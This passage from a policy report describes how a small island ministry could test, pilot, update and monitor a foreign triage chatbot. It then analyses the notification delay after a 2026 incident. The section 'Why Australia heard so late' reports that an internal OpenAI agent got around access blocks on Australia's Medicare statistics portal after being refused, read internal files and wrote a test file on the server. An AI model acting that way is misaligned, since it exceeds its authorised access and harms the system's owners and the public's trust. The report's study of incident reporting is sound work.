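She starts with evidence from abroad. The supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and two evaluations of the model. She checks who did the work, who paid, which version they tested and whether the tests resembled the clinics' use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. If a report doesn't name the version, she can't match it to the service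 on offer. She accepts the security tests because she has no means of repeating them, but she finds nothing in the supplier's evidence about the local language.

The ministry therefore has to make its own test. The nurses write 300 short descriptions of patients in the words people actually use, without copying anyone's medical record. Two experienced clinicians independently decide how urgent each case is, then discuss their disagreements. They classify 60 as emergencies. The chatbot misses three of the 60, or 5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 percent. Even if the chatbot had missed none, the true rate could still be nearly 5 percent. The ministry would need more emergency cases to tell a good system from a mediocre one, and enough in each language to compare results across languages.

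A foreign laboratory might help with this part. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an American programme that lets outside organisations submit data and tasks, then reports how leading models performed. The data are hidden from developers so that they can't train their models on the answers. The programme began in July 2026 with image-and-language models and tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it may not accept triage cases yet. It would also test the underlying models rather than the supplier's complete service. Still, the division of work is sensible, because nurses who know how local patients talk could supply the cases while the laboratory uses its expertise to run the test.

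The ministry then tries the chatbot in one clinic. For the first month, nurses see patients in their usual order while the chatbot records its advice without showing it to them. The doctor compares the nurses' order with the chatbot's advice, especially where the chatbot gave a low priority to someone who later needed urgent treatment. Next, nurses see the advice but make the decision themselves. This may reveal problems that the written test can't, such as nurses following the chatbot when they are tired, or the clinic losing its internet connection at night.

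Updates need their own rules. The ministry asks the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, keep the old version available during that period, and let the clinic switch the service off at any time. The regulator reruns the 300 cases before accepting each update and keeps some of them secret so that the supplier can't prepare for them. A small customer may not get all these terms, though several islands buying together would have a better chance. An open-weight model on the supplier's own computers would change only when the supplier changed it, but someone would then have to install the security fixes that a large developer would otherwise handle.

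The regulator needs reports from both the hospital and the supplier to learn about failures after the launch. Nurses get a simple form for recording bad advice. Every week the doctor reviews patients who returned within two days of a low-priority rating. The contract requires the supplier to report serious failures elsewhere within 72 hours, to a named person and a deputy. News of a problem in another country could then reach the island before the problem harms anyone there. This depends on the developer noticing the problem and telling the supplier, and no one on the island can check whether the developer has done either.

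### Why Australia heard so late

Australia is far better equipped than the island. It has a national cyber security agency and an AI Safety Institute, and it belongs to the international evaluation network. Even so, its government did not learn of a break-in by an AI agent until months after it happened.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent looking for data on medical spending got around blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal after the portal refused it access to some information. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the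 impact relatively minor.

Documents that the government later released to parliament show how long each step took:

| Date, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email | 84 |
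| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute had heard about it | 92 |

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips that the agency checked once a day and that often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But 83 of the 92 days passed before the email arrived, so better training for Australian officials could have saved nine days at most.

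OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary notice and the evidence later, though some checking is reasonable because a vague warning could waste an agency's time. Its reporting framework, published six days after the email, has a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect other organisations, under which OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A private warning to the victim shouldn't have to wait until the weakness is fixed, even if it is reasonable to delay the public notice until then.

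The island's contract wouldn't have helped in a case like this, because Services Australia had not bought the agent, which arrived through a public website. A certificate for a public model might not have covered the agent either, because it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The duty to warn would have to apply even when the victim isn't the developer's customer, under either the law of the developer's home state or an international agreement.

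Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and will use the findings of its inquiry into the breach. The island could copy that legislation, but a foreign developer might ignore it. A shared directory of government contacts would be cheaper and wouldn't need a treaty. The AI Standards Exchange could host one, with a staffed address in each country and a common form for urgent warnings. If the directory had existed, OpenAI would have known whom to contact, though it would still have taken 54 days to find the breach.
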